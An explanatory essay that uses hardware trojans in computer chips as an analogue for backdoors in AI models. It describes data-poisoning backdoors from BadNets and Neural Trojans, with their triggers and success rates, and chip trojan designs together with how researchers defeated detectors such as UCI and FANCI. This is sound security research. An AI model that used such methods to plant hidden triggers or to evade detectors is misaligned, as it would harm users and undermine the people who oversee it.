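# Hardware trojans in computer chips as an analogue for backdoors in AI models

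## How chips and AI models can be given hidden functions

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a computer chip, made by someone involved in designing or manufacturing it. It usually does nothing until a condition chosen by that person occurs. Engineers and defence agencies have worked on the problem since the mid-2000s, because few companies now carry out every step of making a chip themselves. Whoever trains a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, can similarly make it behave normally on almost every input and differently on a few. Researchers call this a backdoor, and some of the earliest work on it took its terms from chip security.

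A processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode and reserves a privileged mode, often called kernel mode, for the operating system. A bit in one of its registers records the current mode, and the circuitry checks that bit before carrying out a sensitive instruction. Suppose an attacker adds a comparator, a circuit whose output switches on only when its inputs equal a fixed value. The attacker connects its inputs to the wires that carry numbers into the divider, and its output to the privilege bit. The chip still divides correctly, but when a program divides one particular number by another, that program can then run sensitive instructions. Kostrzewa (2018), in *Testing a HW Trojan in QEMU for Sparc architecture*, built a trojan of this kind in an emulator, which is software that imitates a processor. When the two operands are 1024 and 64, the emulated processor enters kernel mode,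 and functions that had stopped with an "illegal instruction" error now run.

The trigger is the input, event or state that activates the trojan, here the pair of operands. The payload is what the trojan does once active, here the change of mode. If a comparator checks two 32-bit numbers, only one of the 2^64 possible pairs activates the trojan, and a tester trying a billion random pairs a second would need about 585 years on average to find it. Kostrzewa's values are a poor choice because ordinary software might well divide 1024 by 64. A serious attacker would choose a pair that ordinary software is less likely to use.

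Some hardware trojans have no trigger. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, so that its privilege check always passes. They did this by replacing standard cells, the ready-made blocks, such as NAND gates and inverters, from which design software assembles a digital chip, with cells that compute the opposite result. Replacing three cells was enough in one version of the chip, and two in another. They simulated the altered chips but did not manufacture them. They note that the first program to attempt a forbidden operation would succeed and so reveal the change, and that a version with a trigger would be harder to detect but would require replacing significantly more cells.

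Hardware trojans also vary in their payload, meaning what they do. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) lists trojans that change what a chip computes, leak encryption keys, or make the chip wear out early.

### From specification to finished chip

A chip begins as a specification, a document that lists what the chip must do. Someone who writes a weakness into the specification, such as a debugging port that bypasses the privilege check, is very unlikely to be caught, because everyone who later tests the chip will check it against the specification and find that it matches.

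Engineers then write the design in a hardware description language, which looks like program code but describes registers and the logic between them. A dishonest employee could add a comparator in a line or two. Colleagues could catch it by reading the code, or by running software that looks for redundant lines and conditions that almost never hold. They can also try to prove mathematically that the design does what it should, though a design containing a trojan may still satisfy every property they thought to prove.

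To save time and money, design houses buy much of a modern chip design from other firms as finished blocks, called intellectual-property (IP) cores. The seller of a block can hide a circuit in it. How much the buyer can check depends on the form in which the block arrives. Source code is easier to read than a netlist, which is a list of gates and the connections between them. According to Shakya and colleagues, most blocks arrive as finished layout or in encrypted form, so the buyer can only feed in inputs and look at the outputs.

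Design software turns the chip's code into a netlist of standard cells, places the cells on the chip's surface and routes the wires. A corrupted tool could add or swap cells. The design house can check the netlist against the original code, but it also has to trust the software that does the checking.

The result is a layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. Most design houses send this file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips from other companies' designs. Dorschel and colleagues list the people who could alter it along the way: someone who intercepts the transfer, someone who breaks into the foundry's file storage or submission portal, or a single foundry employee with access to intermediate files. A digital signature would expose a change made in transit, but it offers no protection once the foundry has opened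 the file and started to work on it.

A mask maker, sometimes a separate company, uses the layout file to make the masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit onto silicon. A change to a mask changes every chip printed from it. An inspector could check the masks against the layout file, provided the file is still the one the designers sent.

The foundry has the most scope to alter a chip. It holds every layer of the design, so its engineers can work out what the circuit does, add gates in empty space, or remove existing ones. They can also change a transistor's chemical treatment without changing its shape. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom, so they restrict their study to swapped cells.

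Packaging and testing come last, and Shakya and colleagues count both among the stages at which an attacker could tamper with a chip. A test engineer looks for manufacturing defects by applying input patterns and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. This shows whether the gates in the design work, but it is a poor way to find gates that an attacker has added, especially if they respond to only one input in 2^64.

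To check a finished chip for a trojan, engineers need to compare it with a golden reference, a design or specimen they trust to be clean. If the reference is the layout file, a laboratory can strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer and look for differences. This has a good chance of finding a trojan, but it is expensive and destroys the chip. If the reference is a specimen, the laboratory can leave both chips intact and compare their speed, current or heat. This is harder because of process variation, the physical differences between chips made from the same design, such as slightly thicker wires or faster transistors. If a trojan draws less extra current than the normal variation between chips, the laboratory can't tell the two apart. A stricter threshold catches more trojans but also rejects more clean chips.

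Either comparison can detect only changes made after the reference was created. A comparator in the original code also appears in the layout file, so photographs of the chip will match that file.

Shakya and colleagues reduce the supply chain to three parties (the seller of blocks, the chip developer and the foundry) and work through the seven combinations in which at least one is untrustworthy. An honest chip developer today typically has to worry about its block sellers and its foundry. A customer who buys chips off the shelf has no control over any of the three. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2025 white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examines the case in which dishonest parties cooperate.

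### From training data to deployed model

The chain for a language model has fewer steps. A developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In pretraining, a program adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that the model follows instructions. In deployment, an operator loads the resulting file of weights onto servers and surrounds it with other software, such as filters and standing instructions.

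Different people can tamper with a model at each step. Anyone who publishes a web page may get text into the pretraining data. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples, or an engineer who runs the training, can tamper with the model more directly, and an intruder can replace the finished file. People who receive the model later can search the training data if the developer kept it and shares it, and they can test the model on as many inputs as they like. But they cannot read a list of weights the way an engineer reads hardware description code.

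Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe ways to attack image classifiers that also apply to other AI models. A malicious trainer can add examples with false labels, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. They also examined how people obtained ready-made models, which are handed over much as a chip's layout file is. The most popular collection at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, held 39 models. Its entries could include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, but 22 linked entries had none. One model's hash did not match the file on offer, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected that its author had forgotten to update the hash. Still, users who overlook such a mistake will also overlook a mismatch caused by tampering, and an attacker who can edit the entry can supply a hash that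 matches.

A model backdoor, then, is a behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a neural network and that appears only under conditions that person chose. Gu and colleagues give this a formal statement. The user accepts a network only if its accuracy on a private set of test data reaches some minimum, a\*. Let P(x) equal 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants a network F_adv that meets two conditions:

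- accuracy(F_adv) ≥ a\* on the user's test data;
- for every x with P(x) = 1, F_adv(x) = l(x) ≠ F_honest(x), where l(x) is the attacker's chosen answer and F_honest is the network that honest training would have produced.

The honestly trained model, F_honest, is in effect a golden reference, which the user does not have. A user who could train an honest copy would have had no reason to outsource the training.

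### How the comparison arose

The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) brought hardware trojans onto the public agenda. The board advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its task force had examined where military chips came from. American firms had been giving up their factories because a leading-edge plant cost nearly three billion dollars, which a foundry could spread over many customers. Taiwan had about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity. The Pentagon's share of the chip market had fallen from 7% in the 1970s to 1 or 2%, too little to influence the industry.

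Most of the report concerns supply, trade policy and research funding, but a few pages discuss tampering. The task force wrote that production abroad made it possible for "Trojan horses" to enter military chips, where an adversary could use them to disrupt weapons at critical times. It had little faith in inspection and wrote, "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication". In a briefing reprinted in the report, Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, judged that non-destructive tests were unlikely to establish whether a foreign-made chip had been tampered with. He also asked how the cost of verifying chips would compare with that of building a small factory.

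A Defense Science Board task force argued that an adversary with access during design can affect every unit produced, while later access suits narrower targets. As an example of a narrow operation, it cited Soviet agents who, in the early 1980s, intercepted typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to obtain a copy of every document typed. This shows that a state was willing to tamper with hardware, though the agents altered finished machines rather than chips. Aviation Week's *Defense panel calls for ensuring domestic supply of microelectronics* quoted the panel's call for "urgent action". The Pentagon had already begun to contract with a trusted foundry.

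Twelve years later, two groups described the corresponding attack on neural networks within a few months of each other. Neither paper cites the other. The US government has since started a programme for this field, called TrojAI.

Gu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, using a mixture of ordinary images and copies with one bright pixel added in the corner and false labels. In one version, they trained the network to read each marked digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99% of marked images. Its average error on unmarked images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a normally trained network, so a customer who checked only its accuracy on such images would have found it slightly better. They also trained a traffic-sign detector to identify stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. It did so for 90% of marked stop signs, and its average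 accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a normally trained detector. The detector also misidentified a real stop sign near their office when they put a Post-it note on it.

In these experiments, the customer specifies the network's structure, so the attacker cannot add anything to it. The same layers that recognise signs must also recognise the yellow square, so there is no separate comparator to find. Even so, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons late in the traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

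*BadNets* never mentions hardware trojans. It calls for tools to inspect neural networks like those that exist for debugging software, and it coins the term "model supply chain" by analogy with physical products in general. The case for tracing the idea of neural backdoors to chip security therefore has to rest on the other paper.

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) compare AI backdoors to hardware trojans in a chip engineer's terms. In their scenario, a customer buys a trained network from a vendor as a block of IP, just as a design house buys a memory controller. They trained a small digit reader on 60,000 handwritten digits plus 864 images of the digit 4 in computer fonts, which served as the trigger. Printed 4s produced the attacker's chosen answer 99.2% of the time, and accuracy on handwriting fell only from 97.97% to 97.77%. (Srivastava also co-wrote the white paper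 by Rekhi and colleagues on the chip supply chain.)

They call such trojans "analogous to hardware Trojans" because the product works correctly on the vast majority of inputs, so testing rarely exposes the change, and because rare conditions trigger it. They also name two differences, both of which make the defender's job harder than it is with hardware. A neural network makes occasional mistakes anyway, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of malice, whereas a digital circuit that divides wrongly is faulty. And the customer, who could not have built the network, has no trusted reference copy (a "golden chip" in hardware) to compare it with.

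One of the remedies Liu and colleagues tested, further training on clean data, has no equivalent for a finished chip. After they trained the suspect networks on up to 12,000 clean images, the trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 5.9%, and ordinary accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Retraining was less effective for Gu and colleagues. After they retrained their American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy still dropped from 74.9% to 61.6% when the trigger was present. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues continued training a network with a single hidden layer on its original task, while Gu and colleagues followed the common practice of retraining only the last layers for a new task, which left the neurons that respond to the trigger unchanged.

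Liu and colleagues also tried screening the inputs. Their better filter stopped 99.8% of triggers but wrongly rejected 12.2% of legitimate images, a high error rate for a product in daily use. The triggers were printed digits among handwritten ones, which are fairly conspicuous, and a single bright pixel would probably be harder to screen out.

*PoTrojan* (2018) took the analogy more literally by proposing to insert extra neurons into a finished network, as a chip attacker inserts extra transistors among millions. A customer who knows how many neurons the network should have could detect the additions by counting. Counting would not reveal the attack in *BadNets*, which leaves the number of neurons unchanged.

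## Backdoors written into a chip's design

A dishonest engineer at a design house can hide a trojan in a chip by adding a few dozen lines to its source code. In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues tested how much such an engineer could achieve. They added two hidden mechanisms to the code of Leon3, an open-source processor, and called the results Illinois Malicious Processors. They loaded the altered designs onto an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and ran Linux on it.

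Earlier trojan designs each had a single fixed purpose. One from IBM used 406 gates and could only leak the keys of one encryption method. King and colleagues instead built circuits that give the attacker's software control of the machine, so the attacker can decide later what the software does.

### The Illinois Malicious Processor

The first mechanism attacks memory protection. When a program reads or writes memory, the processor's memory management unit checks that the program has permission. King and colleagues added a small circuit that detects a particular sequence of bytes. Once a program loads that sequence, the unit stops checking, and the program can read and change the operating system's memory. In their demonstration, the program found its own entry in the operating system's records and changed the listed owner to root, the administrator account. The attacker must already be able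 to run a program on the machine, and an alert administrator might find that program.

The login attack doesn't have this weakness. King and colleagues gave the processor an extra "shadow mode", which runs instructions hidden from ordinary software and keeps them in a reserved part of the processor's cache. The attacker sends the machine an unsolicited network packet. The operating system reads the packet to verify its checksum before discarding it, which brings the trigger bytes into the processor. The processor then loads the rest of the packet as a hidden program. When someone logs in with the password "letmein", the program makes the password check succeed for any account, then removes itself after the login. King and colleagues also wrote a hidden program that steals passwords and sends them out over the network, but they tested it only in a simulator.

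| Design | Logic gates | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Leon3 | 1,787,958 | 11,195 |
| With the memory mechanism | 1,788,917 (+959) | 11,263 (+68) |
| With shadow mode | 1,789,299 (+1,341) | 11,312 (+117) |

The additions come to 0.05% and 0.08% of the gates, and the processor still ran at its recommended 40 MHz. To measure the effect on speed, King and colleagues ran ordinary programs while an intruder logged in and stole the password file. The programs slowed by 1.32% when the intruder used the real root password on an unmodified processor, and by 1.34% with the trojan. Leaving shadow mode on all the time slowed them by 13%, which a careful user might notice. Leon3 had very small caches in this test (4 and 8 kilobytes), so the slowdown would presumably be smaller on a larger processor.

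Shadow mode makes up about 1% of the lines of source code, which is larger than its share of the circuit. Someone who read all of the code would have a fair chance of noticing it, but King and colleagues did not test this by giving the code to reviewers.

### Why a design insider is the hardest case

Comparing a chip with its layout file cannot reveal a trojan that an insider added to the design, because the file contains it too. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) raises a similar objection to methods that compare a chip's power use with that of a clean chip, because no clean chip exists if the attacker changed the design. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, faced the same problem in its chip programmes, and so does anyone who receives a neural network's weights without a trusted copy to compare them with.

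The insider also needs no factory access and runs little risk of punishment. Complex designs contain many honest mistakes, and Hicks and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove any particular flaw was deliberate.

The defender still has the code, the specification and a set of tests. A processor's specification describes what each instruction should do, but the designers choose the circuits. Tests cover a tiny part of what those circuits can do. King and colleagues calculated that a processor with 16 registers and modest caches has at least 2^655,872 possible states.

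Most research on this problem assumes that only one or a few designers are dishonest, or that the trojan came in a purchased block. It also assumes that the attacker may know the tests but can't change them, because a separate team usually runs them. If that team is dishonest too, most of the methods below fail.

### Searching for unused circuits

A trojan must not change the outputs during testing, or the testers will see a wrong result. Hicks and colleagues used this to look for trojans by treating any circuit that has no effect on the outputs during testing as suspect.

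The simplest version is to list the lines of code that the tests never run. Hicks and colleagues show how an attacker can get around this with three lines, which use two control bits, c0 and c1, to choose between a correct signal, Good, and a malicious one, Attack:

- X is Good if c0 is 0, and Attack otherwise;
- Y is Good if c1 is 0, and Attack otherwise;
- Out is X if c0 is 0, and Y otherwise.

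| c0 | c1 | X | Y | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Good | Good | Good |
| 0 | 1 | Good | Attack | Good |
| 1 | 0 | Attack | Good | Good |
| 1 | 1 | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Tests that cover the first three rows run every line in both directions, and the output is correct each time because only the fourth row activates the trojan.

Hicks and colleagues therefore compared signals instead of counting lines. Their method, unused circuit identification (UCI), lists every pair of signals in which one influences the other, runs the tests in a simulator, and removes a pair as soon as its two values differ. If a pair's values match throughout the tests, a plain wire could have replaced the circuitry between the two signals without changing any result. In the example, X and Y each differ from Out at least once, but Good and Out match in all three tested rows, so UCI marks all the circuitry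 between Good and Out.

Their full system, BlueChip, then removes the marked circuitry and connects Good directly to Out. It also adds a check that interrupts the processor whenever the removed circuitry would have produced a different value. Software then computes the result of the interrupted instruction in another way. If BlueChip removes a harmless circuit by mistake, the processor therefore still gives correct answers, but more slowly.

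Hicks and colleagues put three trojans into Leon3, two of them based on the mechanisms of the Illinois Malicious Processor. BlueChip blocked all three, but none had been designed with UCI in mind. The processor kept working after two of the attacks. Each design began with about 3,000 pairs. The tests supplied with Leon3 cut these to between 103 and 110, and further tests cut them to between 39 and 46, of which 38 were harmless in every case. The added hardware slowed ordinary programs by about 1.4%, and the software slowed them by 0.3%.

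A year later, two of BlueChip's creators helped to defeat it. In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues wrote a program that builds small circuits from a few types of gate. It keeps a circuit if it behaves normally until two trigger inputs are both 1, and if every connected pair of signals differs at some point in normal operation, so UCI has nothing to mark. The program found 2,317 such circuits, although the researchers stopped each search after ten minutes.

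The smallest of these circuits has two switches and can replace an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both its inputs, A and B, are 1. It also has two trigger inputs, S and T. The first switch produces an internal signal, h, which equals T if S is 1 and A otherwise. The second switch produces the output, which equals B if A is 1 and h otherwise.

| A | B | S | T | h | Output | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
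| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |

The output is correct in the first five rows, and each connected pair of signals differs in at least one of those rows. In the last row, S and T are both 1 and the output is wrong.

Sturton and colleagues used a larger circuit of this kind to build a trojan in Leon3 that switches the processor to kernel mode when one chosen instruction runs twice in a row. They added 19 lines of code and removed 7. The altered processor passed the official certification tests for its instruction set, and UCI did not find the trojan. However, they had to add one use of the chosen instruction to the test suite, because the suite never used it and UCI could detect that part of the trigger circuit was idle. An attacker who knew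 the tests could have chosen an instruction already in them.

They also found that more thorough testing makes UCI weaker. Extra tests can only remove pairs from the list, so with a larger test suite UCI marks fewer innocent circuits but also fewer malicious ones. The extra tests might activate the trojan by chance, but an attacker can make this very unlikely by using a longer trigger.

### Searching for inputs that rarely matter

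FANCI, which Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan published in 2013, needs no tests. It examines the logic itself and looks for inputs that almost never affect an output. For each input it estimates a control value:

control value = (rows of the truth table in which flipping the input changes the output) ÷ (all rows)

*DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) gives the example of a circuit with two normal inputs, d1 and d2, and two trigger inputs. The output is normally d1 AND d2, but it equals d2 when both triggers are 1. An input's control value is the fraction of truth table rows in which flipping that input changes the output. Of the 16 rows here, flipping d2 changes the output in 10, flipping d1 in 6, and flipping either trigger in only 2, so the control values are 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The gap between normal and trigger inputs widens quickly as the trigger gets longer. With 64 trigger inputs,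 flipping one of them matters only if the other 63 already have the right values, so its control value is at most 1/2^63. FANCI marks a wire as suspect if the average control value of its inputs, or a similar measure, falls below a threshold.

FANCI found every trojan in Trust-Hub, a public collection of examples. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, describes a 2013 contest in which FANCI's creators then let other research groups attack it. The attackers could hide a trojan in any design, including one the defenders had never seen. The defenders had about three days in total and spent about an hour on each design after running the tool. They found all the stealthy trojans, including one with a 66-bit trigger, but missed most of the trojans that were often active, such as one that switched on with the chip's reset signal.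 Waksman and colleagues had expected this, and they recommend using FANCI together with ordinary tests, which should catch these trojans.

The contest was easier than real inspection in one respect, because the defenders knew that every design contained exactly one trojan and could keep looking until they found it. A company that checks purchased blocks will find nearly all of them clean and has to decide when to stop looking.

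Waksman and colleagues also mention a weakness in FANCI, which usually did not analyse logic beyond a chip's flip-flops. These store intermediate results until the next tick of the clock. No stealthy trojan in the contest escaped detection because of this weakness, though some took longer to find.

Zhang and colleagues based their attack on this weakness. Their trigger compares four bits at a time instead of all 64 at once, stores the results in flip-flops, and combines them in small groups on later clock cycles. In a four-input AND gate, flipping one input changes the output when the other three are 1, which gives a control value of 0.125, a normal value for legitimate logic. The trojan still behaves as before, but acts a few clock cycles later.

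Zhang and colleagues used a related trick against VeriTrust, a detector they had helped create. VeriTrust flags inputs that testing shows are unnecessary for the chip's normal work. They mixed the trigger signals with legitimate ones so that every input to each piece of logic had some normal use.

The researchers put one trojan of fewer than 200 gates into each of five circuits, which ranged from about 10,000 to 143,000 gates. FANCI found none of them at its recommended threshold of 0.001. When the researchers raised the threshold just enough to catch the trojans, FANCI also wrongly flagged 31% to 44% of the wires, and an engineer would have to check each one. They also adapted ten published trojans to OpenRISC, another open-source processor, and neither UCI nor VeriTrust found any of them after all 12 test programs had run.

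Zhang and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, analysing the logic across several clock cycles, makes the work grow exponentially and makes many honest inputs look unimportant too. They suggest analysing only the most sensitive parts of a chip, such as its encryption circuits, and whatever can influence them. Sturton and colleagues had already identified the underlying difficulty, which is that each detector covers one class of trojan, and its creators have to explain why an attacker could not choose a trojan outside that class.

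### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of tests. An engineer writes down a property, for example that the processor enters kernel mode only after a reset, an interrupt or a request to the operating system. Then either a program called a model checker searches the design's possible states for a violation, or the engineer constructs a proof and has a computer check it. A successful proof covers every input, however rare, so a longer trigger doesn't help the attacker. Sturton and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification would have exposed their trojan, and that the engineer would have had to verify only the logic that controls kernel mode.

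The proof covers only the property that the engineer wrote down. The memory attack in the Illinois Malicious Processor makes the memory management unit ignore the processor's mode without changing it, so a processor with that trojan could still satisfy the property above. A second property, about memory permissions, would catch it, but an attacker could then look for an attack that neither property covers.

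To show that a design contains nothing extra, the engineer would need a complete specification that fixes every output for every input in every state, so that any other behaviour would count as a fault. Real specifications leave some behaviour open, sometimes deliberately. The one Leon3 follows gives designers some freedom over the order in which several processors see each other's changes to memory, and Hicks and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such freedom. Even a complete specification of the digital outputs would not rule out a trojan that leaks a key through the chip's power use.

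Large chips are also hard to verify because each additional bit of storage doubles the number of possible states. In 2014, Zhang and colleagues judged full verification of large circuits to be computationally infeasible. Engineers can instead verify a simplified model of the chip or only its security-critical parts, but then the proof doesn't apply to what they left out.

### Learned detectors and AI-written tests

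Recent detectors learn what trojans look like from examples. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a large language model to convert each module and each line of a design's code into a list of numbers. Classifiers trained on these numbers predict whether a module contains a trojan, which type it is, and which lines belong to it. The accompanying dataset has four families of trojan and more than 17,000 designs, far more than the handful of circuits in the earlier contests, but the researchers made it themselves. Good results on four known families are weak evidence that a detector would catch an insider who studied it first, as Zhang and colleagues did with FANCI.

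*Fast and Accurate Identification of Hardware Trojan Locations in Gate-Level Netlist* (2025) applies a neural network to the graph of gates and connections. Its accuracy depends heavily on how much of the design it marks for inspection. The basic version marks 3.5% of the design on average and is 62.8% accurate. Marking the nearest neighbours of the suspect gates too raises these figures to 5.0% and 73.2%. Adding the second-nearest neighbours raises accuracy to 97.7%, but the engineer then has to inspect 32.1% of the design on average and up to half in the worst case. That is about as much work as FANCI required once its threshold was high enough to catch the trojans in *DeTrust*.

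Someone who buys a finished processor usually has no code to inspect. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write better tests for such a processor in *COVERT*. They simulate an open-source processor with a similar instruction set and find the internal signals that change least often. The model describes the events behind these signals, such as a particular memory fault that occurs while the processor is still handling an earlier one. It then writes programs to cause those events and revises each one until it works. Hasan and colleagues produced about 500 programs for 368 events from one OpenRISC processor and ran them on two other open-source processors, which stood in for purchased chips. The programs set off more than 80% of the triggers built from the rarest 5% of events.

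These tests are suited to finding triggers that depend on rare events that can occur in many processors. They are much less likely to set off a trigger that requires an arbitrary sequence of bytes, like the one in the Illinois Malicious Processor. Even if a test activates a trojan, the tester still has to notice the effect, which is difficult if the payload only records passwords.

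## Circuits added at the foundry and the limits of electrical testing

An attacker at a foundry works from a finished layout file. The design house keeps a clean copy of that file, so comparing the manufactured chip with it could in principle expose a dishonest foundry, though not a dishonest designer. The attacker also has little room to add circuits, because they can't enlarge the chip or move much of what is already on it. The smallest digital circuit previously proposed for giving a program extra privileges took 25 gates. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) achieved the same effect with an analogue trigger about the size of one flip-flop, plus one ordinary gate.

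### A trigger made from a capacitor

A2's trigger contains two capacitors, components that store electric charge. The attacker connects them to a wire in the processor. Each time the wire toggles, the small capacitor shares its charge with the larger one, whose voltage rises by

ΔV = C_unit × (V_DD − V_0) ÷ (C_unit + C_main)

Here C_unit and C_main are the sizes of the small and large capacitors, V_DD is the supply voltage, and V_0 is the large capacitor's voltage before the toggle. If the large capacitor is ten times the size of the small one, each toggle closes one eleventh of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. Ignoring leakage, the voltage passes half the supply on the eighth toggle. But charge leaks away, so the voltage stays close to zero if the wire toggles only occasionally. If the wire toggles quickly enough, the voltage crosses a threshold and the trigger's output changes.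 An extra gate on the reset line of the privilege bit then forces that bit to 1.

The attacker needs a wire that rarely toggles in normal use but is easy to toggle on purpose. Yang and colleagues chose the divide-by-zero flag of the OR1200, an open-source processor. Ordinary programs rarely divide by zero many times in a row, and the OR1200 responds to a division by zero only by setting the flag, so the operating system gets no warning. The attack program divides by zero 500 times in a loop. It then reads a register that always appears as zero to unprivileged programs, so any other value means the attack has worked.

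They also built a two-stage version, with one trigger on the signal for signed division and another on the signal for unsigned division. The program has to alternate between the two kinds of division until both triggers are active, which ordinary software is even less likely to do.

Yang and colleagues had the processor manufactured, using a 65-nanometre process, because simulation alone could not show that this works. Digital simulators don't model stored charge, and analogue simulators are too slow to run a whole processor for thousands of clock cycles. Both versions worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C. They also measured the triggers separately, including a version whose transistors have thicker insulation and so leak less charge.

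| Trigger | Toggles per second | Toggles needed (measured average) | Toggles needed (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transistors | 120 million | 7.4 | 7 |
| Ordinary transistors | 34.3 million | 8.4 | 8 |
| Ordinary transistors | 10.9 million | 11.6 | 10 |
| Thicker insulation | 120 million | 12.6 | 14 |
| Thicker insulation | 9.2 million | 11.6 | 13 |
| Thicker insulation | 1.9 million | 13.5 | 12 |

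At 10.9 million toggles per second, the ordinary trigger did not activate on two of the ten chips. The simulations were otherwise close to the measurements, which matters to an attacker who can't afford a test run and has to rely on simulation. Heat increases leakage, so a hot chip needs more toggles to activate the trigger. An attacker could use this to make a trojan that works only at low temperatures.

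Five ordinary benchmark programs never activated either version at any of the six temperatures. Customers might run many other programs, and one of those could activate the trojan by accident. The activation might well go unnoticed, though, since most software behaves the same with or without extra privileges.

The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 0.0006% of the chip's 2.1 square millimetres. A digital counter that Yang and colleagues built to do the same job took 91 cells and 382 square micrometres. Finding space was easy even though cells already covered 80% of the available area, where 60% to 70% is more typical. Design software usually fills the gaps with cells that do nothing, and an attacker can remove these without affecting the chip.

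Finding the right wires is harder. The foundry receives the layout as shapes, without names that identify which flip-flop holds the privilege bit. It can use standard software to convert the layout back into a netlist, then simulate the netlist and look for wires that rarely toggle (about 3% of the wires in the OR1200 were almost inactive). Yang and colleagues found the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names by running programs that changed the bit at known times. But they had produced the layout themselves and had no customer's delivery date to meet. Their experiment is strong evidence that the circuit works, but it is weaker evidence that a foundry employee could insert the circuit into an unfamiliar chip in time.

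### What factory tests look for

Factories test chips to find manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire or a slow transistor. A common test checks whether a wire is stuck at 0. The test software chooses inputs that should set the wire to 1 and that will produce a different output if the wire is stuck, then repeats this for every wire. One input pattern can check many wires at once, so few patterns are needed. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), needed only 163 patterns to cover an encryption circuit equivalent to 3,147 NAND gates.

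The software derives these patterns from the clean netlist, so none of them targets a gate that the foundry added. They could activate such a gate only by chance, which would take 585 years on average for the comparator described at the start, at a billion tests a second. If the trigger requires two particular 64-bit values in succession, the average rises to about 10^22 years. Jin and Makris describe a trigger that uses a k-bit counter to activate only after the same rare event has happened 2^k times. A2's capacitor also counts events, but it resets when they come too slowly.

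An attacker who knows the tests can do more than avoid them. Many chips test themselves on starting up: a circuit generates pseudo-random inputs, compresses the outputs into a short number called a signature, and compares it with the correct one. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, explain how Becker and colleagues defeated such a test in a random number generator. ("BIST" stands for built-in self-test.)

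The generator produces its numbers by encrypting a 128-bit seed with a 128-bit key. Becker and colleagues altered transistors so that the whole key and all but 32 bits of the seed became constants. Someone who knows the constants then has about four billion possibilities to try instead of 2^128. The output still passed the standard tests for randomness, because encrypting even similar seeds gives results that look unrelated. The altered circuit also had to pass the self-test, but the test's signature had only 32 bits, so an attacker could simulate different sets of constants until one gave the correct signature. Dubrova and colleagues estimate that this would take about two billion attempts on average, which is feasible.

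Their main remedy is to program a key into each chip after manufacture and use it to choose the test inputs, so the foundry can't search for a match in advance. This prevents an attacker from fitting a trojan to the test, but it doesn't make a rare trigger more likely to activate.

### Tests aimed at rare events

Testers can improve their chances of finding a trojan by concentrating on internal signals that rarely take a particular value, since an attacker is likely to build a trigger from these. Wolff and colleagues proposed this in 2008, according to *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), lecture slides from the University of New Mexico. They looked for inputs that would produce chosen combinations of rare values. MERO, a later statistical method, instead uses a compact set of tests meant to make every rare signal take its rare value several times, so the tester doesn't have to guess which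 signals the attacker combined.

If a trigger requires four independent signals to be on together, and each is on in 1% of random tests, all four will be on in about one in 100 million tests. If better tests raise each figure to 10%, all four will be on in about one in 10,000. Better tests therefore help a lot with triggers that combine a few signals at one moment, and according to the slides, Wolff and colleagues claimed success mainly against small trojans of that kind. Jin and Makris objected that an attacker doesn't have to use the rarest events. Tests can also miss triggers that require repeated events. A test that makes the OR1200 divide by zero once sets A2's flag, but the capacitor needs at least seven toggles in quick succession.

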